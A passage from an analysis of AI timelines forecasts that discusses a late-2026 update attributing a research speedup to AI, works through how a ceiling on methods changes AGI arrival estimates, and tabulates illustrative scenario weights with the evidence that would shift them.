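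In November the group changed its forecast again, mostly because METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November 2026. All the forecasters now think an AI system able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI, will arrive before 2028.

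The evidence for these dates is better than a time-horizon trend because it concerns research itself. It still rests heavily on one company and on METR's estimate, for which METR considers anything from 1.3-fold to 3-fold plausible. The group wrote the update in a hurry and couldn't determine why its model's forecast had been wrong. As a check, it used simple extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

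How much the acceleration changes a forecast depends on the ceiling. In the worked case, a 1.7-fold speed-up of algorithmic progress raises the yearly gain from 3-fold to about 6.5-fold (3^1.7), and AGI arrives in 2.1 years instead of 2.8. With a ceiling of 10 and steady compute growth, AGI arrives in 3.3 years with or without the speed-up, because the speed-up only makes methods reach the ceiling sooner. Automated researchers could still arrive on schedule if they require no more than a 55-fold increase in effective compute, which is how much it grows at the faster pace before methods reach the ceiling.

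### Setting the weights

A forecaster who is unsure whether current methods are sufficient for AGI, and whether they are near-optimal, can assign a probability to each of the four combinations. Each combination also needs its own date. The table below uses the worked case with slowing compute. If methods are sufficient, AGI takes 2.8 years when they can keep improving and 4.1 years when they have a ceiling of 10. If they are insufficient but improvable, AGI arrives when the breakthrough does, after an average of 10.4 years. If they are insufficient and near-optimal, the table assumes a million-fold gap rather than a thousand-fold one, which takes 21 years to close.

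| | Sufficient, improvable | Sufficient, near-optimal | Insufficient, improvable | Insufficient, near-optimal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 7.0 years | 2.8 years |
| After evidence for near-optimality only | 25% | 35% | 15% | 25% | 9.0 years | 4.1 years |
| After evidence for sufficiency only | 65% | 15% | 15% | 5% | 5.0 years | 2.8 years |
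| After evidence for both | 25% | 60% | 10% | 5% | 5.2 years | 4.1 years |

The weights are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Evidence for near-optimality alone moves both the mean and the median forecast date later. Evidence for both claims moves the mean earlier and the median later. A failed attempt to beat the Transformer is evidence for near-optimality alone, so it belongs in that row.

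A new method should shift weight towards "improvable" if it keeps a large compute multiplier in training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, or if its multiplier grows with scale. Another saving like the one Magic reported should too, especially if somebody reproduced it with the same training data. Weight should shift the other way if a series of well-tuned comparisons in runs that large finds nothing that beats the standard recipe by more than a factor of 2, while small tests should barely shift it in either direction.

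On whether current methods are sufficient for AGI, Kokotajlo finds two limits of current systems plausible: they don't learn continually from experience, and they need too much data. Progress on either one with ordinary methods and more compute would be evidence that no breakthrough is needed. He would also like to know how much AI systems improve with more time on a task, compared with people. If people keep getting better over weeks and models level off after a few hours, the models may lack something that extra compute won't supply.

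Forecasters should update the growth rates separately from the weights. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he would shorten his timelines if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026 and lengthen them if it doubled or less. Revenue also affects compute, because it determines whether anyone can pay for the training systems of 2030. If growth in chip sales falls towards 1.5-fold a year, it becomes much more important how far methods can still improve, because better methods would be the only fast way to close the gap.

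The most useful evidence would be how quickly results at fixed compute improve as AI takes over more of the research. If they improve faster and faster as AI's share of the work rises, there must be plenty of room left to improve methods. Methods are probably close to their ceiling if AI systems do nearly all the research and have enough compute for experiments, but results still improve no faster than before.
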